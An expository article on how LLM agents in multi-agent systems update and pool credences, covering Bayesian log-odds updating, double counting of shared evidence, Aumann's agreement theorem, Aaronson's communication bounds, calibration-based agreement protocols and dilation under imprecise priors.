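# Belief updating and aggregation across networks of AI systems

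## How an AI system can hold, revise and share a belief

Belief updating is the change in an agent's confidence in a claim when new evidence arrives. Belief aggregation is the combination of several agents' confidence into a group judgment. Statisticians, economists and philosophers developed the theory of both with people in mind, such as jurors, traders or panels of experts. The theory is now relevant to software too, because developers increasingly build systems out of several LLM agents. An LLM agent is a large language model that repeatedly reads inputs, including messages from other agents, and then acts. These agents debate questions, pool forecasts and check each other's work, so each takes the others' outputs as evidence.

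Ten agents' reports that a claim is true may be overwhelming evidence if each agent investigated it separately, but they are worth no more than one agent's opinion if nine of them copied the tenth. Probability theory can quantify the evidence in both cases.

### Credences and evidence

A credence is the probability that an agent gives to a claim. The prior is the credence before the agent takes a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the credence afterwards. A private signal is evidence that only one agent sees. Its strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a sensor gives the right reading 70% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, a reading of "true" has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and a reading of "false" has a ratio of 3/7.

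Bayes' rule is simplest when it uses odds, $p/(1-p)$, in place of the probability $p$. The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

$$\text{posterior log-odds} = \text{prior log-odds} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(e_i \mid \text{true})}{P(e_i \mid \text{false})}$$

A signal of accuracy $q$ therefore adds $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ if it favours the claim and subtracts the same amount if it does not. A log-odds value $z$ corresponds to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The sum is valid only if the pieces of evidence $e_i$ are independent given the truth, meaning that once the truth is fixed, one signal carries no information about another.

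Suppose an agent starts with a prior of 0.5 and receives three such signals of accuracy 0.7, two for the claim and one against. The prior log-odds are 0, and the signals add 0.847, 0.847 and −0.847. The total is 0.847, which gives a posterior of 0.7. A single favourable signal would have given the same result, because the signal against cancels one of the signals for. Only the difference between the number of signals for and against matters here, so twelve for and eleven against would also give 0.7.

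The same arithmetic applies to the ten agents. If each had an independent signal of accuracy 0.7 and reported what the signal favoured, the odds would be $(7/3)^{10}$, about 4,800 to 1, and the credence should be 0.9998. If nine copied the first, the odds would be 7/3 and the credence should be 0.7. If the ten reports came from three independent sources, the credence should be about 0.93. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, describe the same ambiguity on social media, where every user sees one AI-generated credibility label beside a news story. Users may agree because they judged the story separately or because they relied on the label.

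Bayesian updating also restricts how a credence can move over time. The credence of a Bayesian agent is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value, given the history so far, equals its present value: $E[X_{t+1} \mid \text{history}] = X_t$. If the agent expected its credence to rise on average, it should already have raised it. Suppose the agent is at 0.7 and about to see one more signal. It assigns probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 to a favourable signal, which would raise its credence to 0.845, and probability 0.42 to an unfavourable one, which would return its credence to 0.5. The probability-weighted average of the two outcomes is 0.7, the agent's present credence.

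The expectation has to be calculated with the agent's own credence, though. An observer who knows that the claim is true would expect the agent's credence to rise, to 0.74 on average. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2014), a survey of the mathematics of opinion networks, uses the martingale property to show that each Bayesian agent's credence settles at a limit, since any martingale confined between 0 and 1 converges.

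None of this guarantees that a credence matches the world. The usual test is calibration. An agent is calibrated if claims to which it gives credence $p$ turn out true a fraction $p$ of the time. This is weaker than it sounds. An agent that gives 0.5 to heads on every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated, but its credences don't help anyone predict how a toss will land.

### Reading a credence off a language model

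A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. It generates text by repeatedly drawing a token from that distribution and appending it. No number in the model is labelled as its credence in a claim, so a researcher has to infer that credence.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish three ways to estimate a model's credence in a claim, such as the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. A researcher can ask the model whether the claim is true or false and read the probability it gives to the token "True". The researcher can also ask the model how confident it is and treat the stated number, say 75%, as its credence. The third method is to ask the model a hundred times who directed the film and count the answers. If 95 of them are "David Fincher",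 that suggests a credence of about 0.95.

A next-token probability may not match a credence, because it belongs to a token at one place in a text, while a credence belongs to a whole proposition. The token's probability also changes with the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held models' answers fixed and varied only what came before them. The average token score of the same answers was 0.149 after little more than the question, and 0.732 after the prompt that had asked for a guess and a probability. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out that if a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the probability of its first token does not measure the probability of the answer it eventually gives.

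A stated number avoids that problem, since the model can reason before reporting it. But the number is only one sample of generated text, so another sample might differ, and it can also shift with the wording of the question. Keeling and Street note a further worry from the research literature that a model could produce calibrated numbers merely by imitating a calibrated person.

Repeated sampling averages out chance, but the resulting frequencies depend on the sampler's settings. The most important is temperature, $T$, which controls how strongly sampling favours the likelier tokens. With two possible answers, temperature raises the odds between them to the power $1/T$. Suppose the model gives "True" a probability of 0.75 at $T=1$, which is odds of 3. At $T=0.5$ the odds become 9, and "True" appears in about 90 samples out of 100. Close to $T=0$ it appears in practically all of them. Lowering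 the temperature leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it is hard to say that its credence has gone up. Keeling and Street suggest that $T=1$, with draws from the full distribution, is the least arbitrary choice. For one-token answers to the same prompt, the frequencies then converge on the next-token probabilities. Sampling answers and reading next-token probabilities still give different results when the model reasons before answering.

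These numbers may not reflect real credences. Keeling and Street think language models plausibly have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat belief as a hidden variable that each answer reflects with some noise. They give a model 16 differently framed questions about one case, which ask for a probability, a decision or a bet, and test whether a single number can predict the answers. A stated credence is then a measurement with some error. That is enough for the study of networks, which needs a number that predicts what an agent will do, whether or not the agent has a mind.

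Smolin and Wilder also ask whether the belief belongs to the underlying model or to one running instance together with the text in its context. The second option matters a great deal for networks, because ten agents built on one model can hold ten different credences when each has read different messages.

### Who sees whose output

Mossel and Tamuz represent a network as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is an agent, and an arrow from one agent to another means that the first observes the second. The second need not observe the first. The graph records who sees whose output, and without that record nobody can tell how many separate pieces of evidence lie behind the agents' agreement.

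*What Do Agents Communicate?* (Chun and Ahmed, 2026) describes several designs developers use for LLM agents. In a sequential design, each agent reads all the earlier responses before writing its own. In a debate design, two agents argue opposite sides and a judge reads both. In what the paper calls collective refinement, every agent first answers alone, then reads all the answers and revises its own in later rounds. If ten agents give the same answer in the first round of collective refinement, they have at least done so without seeing one another's answers, whereas only the first agent in a sequential chain answers without seeing any others.

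### What agents pass on

An arrow in the graph does not specify what one agent sends to another. An agent can send the raw evidence, its credence, only its choice, or an argument, and each of these leaves out different information.

Sharing raw evidence loses the least information, because the receiver can work out the likelihood ratio for itself and recognise an item it has already counted. But there can be a lot of evidence to send. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes one agent that holds a manual of yes-or-no service decisions, one for each error code, and another that knows which code has come up. With 64 entries, a request for the right entry takes 6 bits and the reply takes 1. If the agent with the manual has to speak first, it must send on the order of 64 bits, one for each entry, to be reliably useful. Agents also tend to reword the evidence they forward,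 and the reworded version can include the sender's mistaken inferences along with the facts.

A credence compresses everything an agent has seen into one number. Sometimes the number is all a receiver needs. Chu and Shen show that if the private signals are independent given the truth and whatever information the agents share, the credences suffice, provided the receiver corrects for the shared part. In log-odds, with $n$ agents at $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ and shared information that by itself supports $\ell_0$, the right total is

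$$\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - (n-1)\,\ell_0$$

In one task, three agents monitor a machine. All three see the same inspection report, and each has a private sensor with an accuracy of 0.7. Suppose the inspection alone supports a credence of 0.8 that the machine is faulty, and all three sensors also indicate a fault. Each agent then arrives at a credence of 0.90. A receiver that adds up the three log-odds gets 0.999 instead of the correct 0.98, because it counts the inspection three times.

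In other cases no correction can help. Chu and Shen imagine one agent that knows which of two connector types a customer ordered and another that knows which type the warehouse delivered. If the types are independent and equally likely, each agent gives a credence of 0.5 to a match, whatever it has seen. The agents learn nothing from exchanging these credences, however many times they do it, but exchanging the two facts would show them whether the types match. Both agents are perfectly calibrated throughout. Mossel and Tamuz give a bare mathematical version in which two agents each see a separate fair coin toss and the claim is that the tosses differ. In such cases the answer depends on how the pieces of evidence combine, and no single agent's credence contains that information.

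Sharing only a choice loses even more information about an agent's credence. In the models that Mossel and Tamuz survey, a choice between two options is the agent's credence rounded to 0 or 1, so an agent at 0.51 and an agent at 0.99 send the same message. Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, built a similar network of 48 LLM agents. They read each agent's credence from next-token probabilities, reduced it to the most probable label ("correct", "incorrect" or "neither"), and showed the neighbours only a summary of which agents agreed, disagreed or were unsure.

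A receiver can still learn from an agent's choice alone, but it has to know how the agent made that choice. If the agent followed its own signal of accuracy 0.7, its vote has a likelihood ratio of 7/3. If it would have voted the same way whatever its signal, the ratio is 1 and the vote carries no information.

Arguments are a different kind of message because they carry reasons, which most models of how opinions spread leave out. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) includes them by treating an argument as evidence that one agent communicates to another, with its strength measured by the likelihood ratio. Agents can choose which arguments to share at random, by recency or by impact.

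Information is lost when an agent chooses which evidence to share. An agent might have six independent pieces of evidence, each of the usual strength, three for the claim and three against, and a credence of 0.5. If it passes on only the three in favour, a receiver that starts at 0.5 and takes them at face value moves to 0.93, even though all three are sound.

Real messages between LLM agents mix these forms. Chun and Ahmed sort the content of such messages into answers (bare choices), reasoning (arguments), checks of that reasoning, references to other agents, and statements that an answer has not changed. Their scheme has no category for a stated credence.

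### Three assumptions

The classical theorems about groups of agents depend on assumptions that nobody made with language models in mind. One is a common prior, meaning that agents would hold the same credences if they had seen the same evidence. This assumption lets an agent treat a difference between its credence and another's as a sign of evidence it has not seen. The agreement theorem, according to which Bayesian agents cannot knowingly go on disagreeing, also depends on it.

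Another assumption is that the agents update by Bayes' rule. For one agent with a few signals, this is simple arithmetic. In a network, the agent must also work out what each neighbour's choice reveals about that neighbour's evidence, including whatever the neighbour had inferred from others. *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (2018) proves that computing the right credence in a standard model of such a network, or even approximating it in a meaningful way, is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which no efficient general method is known. No system in a large network can therefore be expected to do exact Bayesian updating, and experiments are needed to show whether language models can do it even in the one-agent case.

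The last assumption is that errors are independent across agents, meaning that, given the truth, one agent's mistake does not make another's more likely. The figure of 0.9998 for ten agreeing agents depends entirely on this assumption. There is reason to doubt it, because language models learn from overlapping data and many multi-agent systems run copies of a single model. It is also hard to satisfy together with the assumption of a common prior. Copies of one model with the same instructions are the most likely to draw the same conclusion from the same evidence, and for the same reason they are the most likely to make the same mistakes.

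## Two agents exchanging estimates until they agree

In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann proved the agreement theorem, which shows that two Bayesian agents with a common prior cannot, in his phrase, "agree to disagree". If their credences are common knowledge between them, those credences must be equal, even if the agents have seen different evidence.

### Aumann's theorem

In the theorem, a state is a complete description of everything relevant, and exactly one state is true. An agent's evidence sorts the states into groups, which together form a partition. The agent learns which group contains the true state but can't tell the states within that group apart.

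*Agreeing to Disagree and Dilation* (Zhang, Liu and Seidenfeld, 2017) lists the conditions under which two agents must agree. Both start with the same prior over the states. Each agent has a partition that divides the states into groups, privately learns which group contains the true state, and updates by Bayes' rule. The shared prior, both partitions and the use of Bayes' rule are common knowledge, which means that each agent knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. If the agents' posteriors for a claim are also common knowledge, they are equal. The prior has to be a single probability function, since agents who share an imprecise prior can agree to disagree.

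The proof starts with $C$, the smallest set of states that both agents commonly know to contain the true one. $C$ consists of whole groups from agent 1's partition. Agent 1's posterior must be the same number, $p_1$, in every group, or it would not be common knowledge. The probability of the claim given $C$ is an average of those posteriors, so it is also $p_1$. The same reasoning for agent 2 gives $p_2$. Because the agents share a prior, they assign the claim the same probability given $C$, so $p_1 = p_2$. If their priors were different, these probabilities could differ.

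### Taking turns to announce a credence

Aumann's theorem leaves open how the agents' credences become common knowledge. In 1982 the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis described a procedure that makes them common knowledge. Agent 1 announces its credence. Agent 2 works out which states are compatible with that announcement, updates, and announces its own credence. The agents then keep taking turns. Each announcement either shrinks the set of states compatible with everything announced so far or leaves it unchanged. A finite set can shrink only a finite number of times. Once neither agent's announcement shrinks it, both credences are common knowledge and, by Aumann's theorem, equal.

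Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with four equally likely states arranged in a grid. Agent 1 can tell the rows apart, and agent 2 can tell the columns apart.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | w1 | w2 |
| Row 2 | w3 | w4 |

The true state is w2, and the claim is that the state is w4. Agent 1 sees row 1, which excludes w4, so its credence is 0. Agent 2 sees column 2, where w2 and w4 are equally likely, so its credence is 1/2. This disagreement doesn't contradict Aumann's theorem, because neither agent knows the other's credence. Agent 1, for example, can't rule out that agent 2 sees column 1 and also has a credence of 0.

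Agent 1 now announces 0. It would have announced 1/2 if it had seen row 2, so agent 2 learns that the state is in row 1. Only w2 is in both row 1 and column 2, so agent 2's credence falls to 0. The agents agree after one announcement.

In this example, the agents reach the same credence they would have reached by telling each other what they saw. That doesn't always happen, as with the two agents who each knew one connector type. It also fails in the grid if the claim is "the state is w1 or w4". Every row and every column contains one state that makes the claim true and one that makes it false, so each agent has credence 1/2 whatever the state. Both credences are common knowledge from the start, so announcing them tells neither agent anything new. Aumann's theorem guarantees that the credences are equal, but not that they use all the evidence.

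### How many messages it takes

A procedure that ends after finitely many messages might still take absurdly long. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), suspected that this was why honest, rational people fail to agree, and proved himself wrong. His result concerns approximate agreement. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the current credences, the agents $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-agree when

$$\Pr\left[\,|c_1 - c_2| > \varepsilon\,\right] \le \delta$$

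Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap that still counts as agreement, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of a larger gap, calculated under the common prior. Aaronson shows that the announcement procedure achieves this level of agreement after at most $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages. To agree within 0.25 with probability 0.75, the agents need at most 64 messages. Agreement within 0.1 with probability 0.9 takes at most 1,000, and agreement within 0.01 with probability 0.99 takes at most a million. The bound doesn't depend on how much evidence the agents have seen.

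Two bits per message are enough, so the agents don't need to send exact credences, whose unlimited decimal places could carry unlimited information. Each agent announces only whether its credence is well above, well below or close to that of an imaginary onlooker who shares the prior and has heard only the conversation. The number of messages is still of order $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$, although the constant in Aaronson's proof rises from 1 to 3,072.

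The proof tracks the mean square of the credences over all states. When agent 1 announces its credence, agent 2's evidence comes to include that number. Agent 1's credence is then the average of the credences that agent 2 might move to. Spreading numbers out around a fixed average raises their mean square, by exactly the mean squared gap:

$$\mathbb{E}[c_2^2] - \mathbb{E}[c_1^2] = \mathbb{E}[(c_2 - c_1)^2]$$

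In the grid, with w4 as the claim, agent 1's credence is 0 in two states and 1/2 in the other two, so its mean square is 1/8. After the announcement, agent 2 knows the state, so its credence is 1 in w4 and 0 elsewhere, and its mean square is 1/4. The agents' credences differ by 1/2 in w3 and w4 and by 0 in the other two states, so the mean squared gap is 1/8, which equals the increase in the mean square. Until the agents $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-agree, every message adds more than $\delta\varepsilon^2$ to the mean square. The mean square cannot exceed 1, so they can exchange at most $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages before they $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-agree.

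The same averaging property makes Bayesian conversation look odd. In Aaronson's example, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice, after hearing this, still puts the chance at 90%. Alice should then expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, rather than the 10% or 15% he might give out of politeness. An agent that always moves halfway towards the number it reads is therefore not following the procedure, even if two such agents converge.

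The bound is nearly tight for this procedure. Aaronson constructs a case in which each announcement settles one disagreement and opens another of the same size, so the agents need almost $1/\varepsilon^2$ messages. In the same case, one message from each agent would be enough if they sent noisy copies of some of their evidence instead of their credences.

The computation between messages is much more demanding. Aaronson gives a version that agents with limited computing power can imitate, but its running time is exponential in $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$. Even for $\varepsilon = \delta = 1/4$, that quantity is $4^9$, about 262,000, and he concedes that the method is not practical.

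### Calibration in place of a prior

A trained model can't be expected to carry out that computation, and it may have no prior to start from. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replace both assumptions with a form of calibration. Their two parties are a model and a human, such as a diagnostic system and a doctor, but the human could equally be a second model. The parties face a long series of cases, one a day, and each day runs as follows:

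1. Each party sees its own information about the case.
2. The model announces a prediction between 0 and 1.
3. The human answers with a prediction, the model answers that, and so on.
4. They stop as soon as two successive predictions are within $\varepsilon$ of each other.
5. Both learn the actual outcome.

Each party must satisfy "conversation calibration". For example, across all the days on which the human announced 0.4 in some round and the model answered 0.7 in the next, the outcomes must average 0.7. In practice, the condition groups the other party's predictions into narrow ranges and allows a small error. A Bayesian with a correct prior meets it automatically. A system with no prior can meet it too, because it only has to compare its past answers with what happened. The condition uses only the last two predictions in the conversation, which keeps the number of comparisons manageable.

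Collina and colleagues show how to turn any predictor into a party of this kind. The system announces the predictor's first prediction unchanged. For later rounds, it keeps a separate record for each combination of round number and the range containing the other party's last prediction. A simple algorithm uses the matching record to choose the next prediction, then updates that record once the outcome is known.

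Calibration ensures that predictions become more accurate while the parties disagree. Suppose the human announced 0.4 and the model answered 0.7 on 100 days. If the model is calibrated, the event happened on 70 of them. Over those 100 days, the mean squared error is 0.30 for the human's prediction and 0.21 for the model's. The improvement of 0.09 is the square of the gap between the predictions. So in every round, each conversation either ends or contributes an improvement of at least $\varepsilon^2$. While a fraction $\delta$ of the conversations are still running, the error averaged over all days falls by at least $\delta\varepsilon^2$ a round. This error starts at 1 or less and can't go below 0, so on all but a fraction $\delta$ of days the parties agree within $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ rounds, which is Aaronson's bound without the assumption of a prior.

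With a finite record the calibration is imperfect, and the bound becomes $1/(\varepsilon^2\delta - \beta)$, where $\beta$ is an error term that shrinks as days accumulate. Once $\beta$ falls to half of $\varepsilon^2\delta$, the limit is $2/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ rounds, or 128 for $\varepsilon = \delta = 1/4$. This takes on the order of $1/(\varepsilon^6\delta^3)$ days, a vast improvement on Aaronson's running time, which has the same expression in its exponent. With the constant in the proof, it is still about 3.6 billion days for $\varepsilon = \delta = 1/4$. But the guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the outcomes, and ordinary data may need far fewer days.

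The parties also become more accurate. After $k$ rounds, if at least a fraction $\delta$ of conversations last that long, the average squared error is at least $k(\varepsilon^2\delta - \beta)$ lower than that of either party's first predictions. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$ and a negligible $\beta$, the reduction averages at least 0.001 per round. Since squared error cannot be negative, this also limits the length of conversations. If the better party starts with a squared error of 0.2, at most 200 rounds can pass before nine in ten conversations have ended.

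The approach extends to $n$ parties if one party is calibrated with respect to each of the others, and each of them is calibrated with respect to that party. The limit is then $2n/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ rounds.

The method requires feedback: both parties must repeatedly learn the outcomes in a stream of comparable cases. A forecasting system may get such feedback. The theorem therefore doesn't cover two LLM agents that debate a single question and never learn the answer, although Collina and colleagues think someone could adapt the framework to such debates.

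### When agreement also pools the evidence

Calibration doesn't help the agents who were stuck at 1/2, because both are already perfectly calibrated. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ask in *Collaborative Prediction* when the agreed prediction is as good as one made from the pooled information.

Their answer compares predictors that use only agent 1's information, predictors that use only agent 2's, and joint predictors that use both. The "weak learning" condition holds if, whenever some joint predictor beats the best constant guess, at least one agent has a predictor using only its own information that also beats that guess, even slightly. The condition fails for the claim "w1 or w4" because a joint predictor is perfect but neither agent alone can improve on a guess of 1/2.

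Each agent must also meet a stricter standard than calibration. On the days when an agent replies with 0.7 to the other's 0.4, no predictor in its own set may do better than 0.7. If both agents meet this standard for long enough, they reach a round in which neither can improve the predictions. If a joint predictor could still beat 0.7 on the days when the prediction in that round is 0.7, the weak learning condition implies that one of the agents would have a predictor of its own that also beat 0.7. Neither agent has one, so no joint predictor does better.

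Linear predictors, which are weighted sums of the available features, satisfy the condition. Two agents that exchange only predictions can therefore match the best weighted sum of all their features. The back-and-forth is necessary, as Collina and colleagues show with a case where every optimal predictor is linear but no formula applied to the agents' initial predictions can match the optimal joint predictor. They also extend the result to Bayesians, whose agreed credence is at least as accurate as the best linear function of their pooled evidence, whatever their common prior. This guarantee can be empty, as it is for "w1 or w4", where the best linear function of row and column is the constant 1/2.

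*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) proves a stronger result under a stronger assumption, called "rectangle substitutes", which roughly means that each agent's evidence is worth less to someone who already has the other's. Under this condition, any procedure that brings the agents to agreement also makes them accurate, and once they are close to agreement, they stay fairly close. Without the condition, as Aaronson warns, agents can nearly agree for many rounds and then disagree sharply.

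Agreement may be the wrong goal. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) measures a joint decision by the smallest number of bits, $b$, that would let the agents choose the best action. It gives problems in which the agents agree on an action immediately but earn an expected reward of at most $2^{-b/2}$, where the highest possible reward is 1. For $b = 10$, that is about 0.03. The agents can instead continue until they reach "lasting agreement", which further talk would never overturn, but this can take a number of rounds proportional to the number of observations an agent might have made. Reporting the observation directly can be much shorter, since 20 bits are enough to identify one of a million possible observations.

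Bedaywi and colleagues instead search directly for a good message scheme. Their algorithm sorts each agent's possible observations into a few classes that matter for the decision, and each agent reports the class of its observation. If a short scheme exists, the algorithm finds one that performs nearly as well and whose length doesn't depend on the number of possible observations. In the grid, a single bit that gives the row achieves what no number of credence announcements can. But the algorithm needs to know the probability of each pair of observations, so it again requires something very like the common prior.

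### Many agents and no common prior

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) keeps the Bayesian agents but lets their priors differ. $N$ agents, some human and some AI, try to $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-agree on $M$ objectives, each a separate quantity to estimate. The prior distance is the smallest total change, summed over all states, that would give the agents a common prior. If one agent assigns probability 0.25 to each of four states and another assigns them 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the distance is 0.15 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.30.

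Nayebi's main result is that the agents need at most on the order of

$$MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

messages, where $D$ is the number of states in the largest task. The prior distance doesn't appear. The first term is the cost of talking until a common prior exists, and the second is the cost of agreeing after that. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe a state, $D$ is about a billion, whereas Aaronson's bound doesn't depend on the number of facts at all. Doubling the number of agents multiplies the second term by 128.

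Agents can reach a common prior in the sense that they can exchange evidence until a single prior could account for all their posteriors. In the grid, this happens as soon as agent 2 learns the row, because it then knows the state and its original prior no longer affects its credence.

The argument assumes that as long as the agents disagree, some announcement will give one of them new information. Aumann's theorem guarantees this when the agents have a common prior, but it can fail when they don't. For example, two agents who have no private evidence, hold priors of 0.3 and 0.7, and know each other's priors can announce those numbers forever without learning anything. At least in this early version of the analysis, the upper bound seems to need the further assumption that the agents have enough private evidence to exchange.

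Nayebi also proves that some problems require on the order of $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits under any procedure. The agents in the proof share a common prior, so the bound does not depend on differing priors. Each agent holds one private number, and the group has to agree on a quantity proportional to the sum. Nayebi shows that any two agents need on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits between them, and multiplies by the number of pairs. For 1,000 agents and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, about 500,000 pairs each need between five and six bits, for a total of nearly 3 million bits. Nayebi takes the bound to show that agreement among very many agents, or on very many tasks, faces a barrier that no protocol can remove.

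But the multiplication looks wrong, because many pairs can use the same bits. One agent could collect a rounded copy of everyone's number, add them up and send back the sum. At 17 bits per message, this takes about 34,000 bits for 1,000 agents, and the number of bits grows only slightly faster than $N$. It grows quadratically if every pair has to settle its differences separately, so the amount of communication in large groups depends heavily on who talks to whom. The factor $M$ is harder to avoid, since messages about one objective don't help with an unrelated one.

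### Whether two trained models share a prior

The best-known defence of the common prior is about where priors come from. If two people have different priors, something must have caused the difference, perhaps their friends or their schooling. They had the same prior before that influence, so the influence is evidence that one of them received and the other didn't. Aaronson takes this reasoning from Cowen and Hanson and follows it back to DNA, asking how much confidence an opinion deserves if different genes would have produced the opposite one.

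The question also applies to language models if "genes" is replaced with "random seed". But the question is about what a rational agent ought to do, while the theorems depend on the prior that the agents actually update from. Treating a model's initial random weights as its prior and its training data as evidence doesn't help much, because those weights don't encode sensible credences about anything. Training also isn't Bayesian updating on the data, and some of it teaches a model how to respond rather than what is true.

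A more useful test is to give two models the same evidence and compare their credences. Copies of one model with the same instructions should give the same credences, apart from sampling noise. Copies with different instructions may not, because Kim and Kang found that earlier text can change the score of an unchanged answer. Models from different developers have overlapping training data, which probably makes their credences similar on well-documented subjects, but we have no reason to assume the same for other subjects. Whether a language model updates coherently enough to have a prior at all is a separate question.

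Even a shared prior would not be enough. Agent 2 could interpret the announcement of 0 only because it knew what agent 1 would have announced in the other row. A model that reads "70%" in another model's message rarely knows what the other model saw, let alone what it would have reported if it had seen something else. The $\delta$ in Aaronson's bound is also a probability under the agents' own prior. If that prior is badly wrong about the world, the agents still expect to agree, but the bound doesn't guarantee that they will. Calibration is the safer assumption for trained models, because a developer with enough resolved cases can check it without knowing either model's prior.

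## A shared imprecise prior that blocks agreement

Two agents can disagree permanently, even when each knows the other's credence, if they share a set of probability functions instead of the single prior in Aumann's theorem. The cause is dilation, in which a credence becomes less precise no matter what evidence the agent receives.

### Credences represented by sets

An agent with an imprecise credence has a set of probability functions, called a credal set, instead of just one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member has one probability function. The lower probability of a claim is the lowest credence any member gives it, and the upper probability is the highest. Together they form an interval such as [0.4, 0.6].

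One reason to use sets is that a single number can't show whether an agent has plenty of balanced evidence or none. An agent that has seen a coin land heads on 50 of 100 tosses may give heads a credence of 0.5, and so may an agent that knows nothing about the coin. With credal sets, the informed agent can keep 0.5 while the ignorant one holds [0, 1].

Sets of probabilities are also useful when an agent knows how probable two events are but not how they are related. If each has a probability of 1/2, the probability that both happen could be anything from 0 (they never occur together) to 1/2 (they always do). To pick a single number in that range, the agent would have to assume a relationship it has no evidence for.

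A set can also represent a divided group. Suppose two advisers consider events X and Y independent, but one gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. Averaging their opinions gives X and Y a joint probability of 5/18, whereas independence would require 1/4. Keeping both opinions in a set avoids introducing this correlation, which neither adviser believes in.

When evidence arrives, Bayes' rule updates each member of the set separately, and the new interval runs from the lowest posterior to the highest. Each member's credence is still a martingale, but the ends of the interval need not be, because different members may supply the lower end before and after the evidence.

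### Evidence that widens the interval

Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, illustrate the effect with an example from the statistician Peter Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second result may depend on the first. The agent doesn't know the strength or direction of the dependence. Its credence that the first toss landed heads is exactly 0.5, because every member of its credal set assigns it that probability. But on some members the two tosses always match, on others they never do, and the rest fall in between.

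The agent now learns that the second toss landed heads. The members on which the tosses always match now assign probability 1 to heads on the first toss, and those on which they never match assign 0. The agent's credence in heads on the first toss has therefore widened from 0.5 to [0, 1]. Learning that the second toss landed tails would have widened it just as much, with the two probabilities swapped.

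*Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) investigates when this happens. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) notes that it conflicts with a familiar Bayesian result, published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1967, that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. An agent with a single prior can always look at the evidence and then choose as it would have chosen anyway, so looking can't hurt, and it helps whenever the evidence points to a better choice.

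Suppose the agent can pay 0.40 for a ticket worth 1 if the first toss landed heads. Before it sees the second toss, the ticket's expected value is 0.50 under every distribution in the set, so the agent buys it and expects to gain 0.10. After it sees the second toss, the expected value is 0 under some distributions, however that toss landed. If the agent judges each option by its worst expected value across the set, it will now refuse the ticket. It should therefore be willing to pay up to 0.10 to avoid seeing the second toss. This preference depends on the worst-case rule as well as on dilation, and Seidenfeld responds by giving up the rule.

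### A standing disagreement over four states

Zhang and colleagues show what dilation does to a conversation. They use the grid from the previous section, with w1 and w2 in row 1 and w3 and w4 in row 2, and the claim "w1 or w4". Agent 1 sees the row. Agent 2 sees nothing. Their shared credal set contains every prior of the form

$$0.8 \times \text{uniform} + 0.2 \times q$$

where $q$ is any distribution over the four states. Every state therefore has a probability of at least 0.2, and the spare 0.2 can go anywhere.

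Agent 2's interval for the claim is [2/5, 3/5]. The claim gets 0.2 from each of its two states, plus any share of the spare 0.2, from none to all.

If agent 1 sees row 1, only w1 and w2 remain possible. Its credence in the claim is lowest when the spare probability is all on w2, and highest when it is all on w1:

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.4} = \frac{1}{3}, \qquad \frac{0.4}{0.4+0.2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

In row 2, the same calculation with w4 in place of w1 and w3 in place of w2 again gives [1/3, 2/3]. The interval widens because the spare probability is a fifth of the total before agent 1 looks, but can be 0.2 out of 0.6, or a third, within the row that agent 1 sees.

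Agent 2 can work this out in advance. When agent 1 announces [1/3, 2/3], agent 2 learns nothing, because agent 1 would have announced the same interval in the other row. Agent 1 also learns nothing when agent 2 announces [2/5, 3/5]. Both intervals are common knowledge from the start, so neither agent has a reason to revise its interval.

The difference could affect what the agents do. If an action is worthwhile only when the claim's probability exceeds 0.38, it is worthwhile under every member of agent 2's set but only some members of agent 1's. The agent with no evidence also has the narrower interval, so a receiver that trusts whichever agent reports the narrower one would trust the wrong agent.

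### Why the disagreement requires dilation

Zhang and colleagues' theorem covers two agents who start with the same credal set, update every member by Bayes' rule, and announce their credences until the announcements convey nothing new. Let $C$ be the set of states still possible after the announcements. If neither agent's evidence dilates the claim within $C$, the agents finish with the same lower and upper probabilities for it. An agent's evidence dilates the claim if, in every group of the agent's partition that is still possible, the claim's probability interval contains, and is wider than, its interval given $C$ alone.

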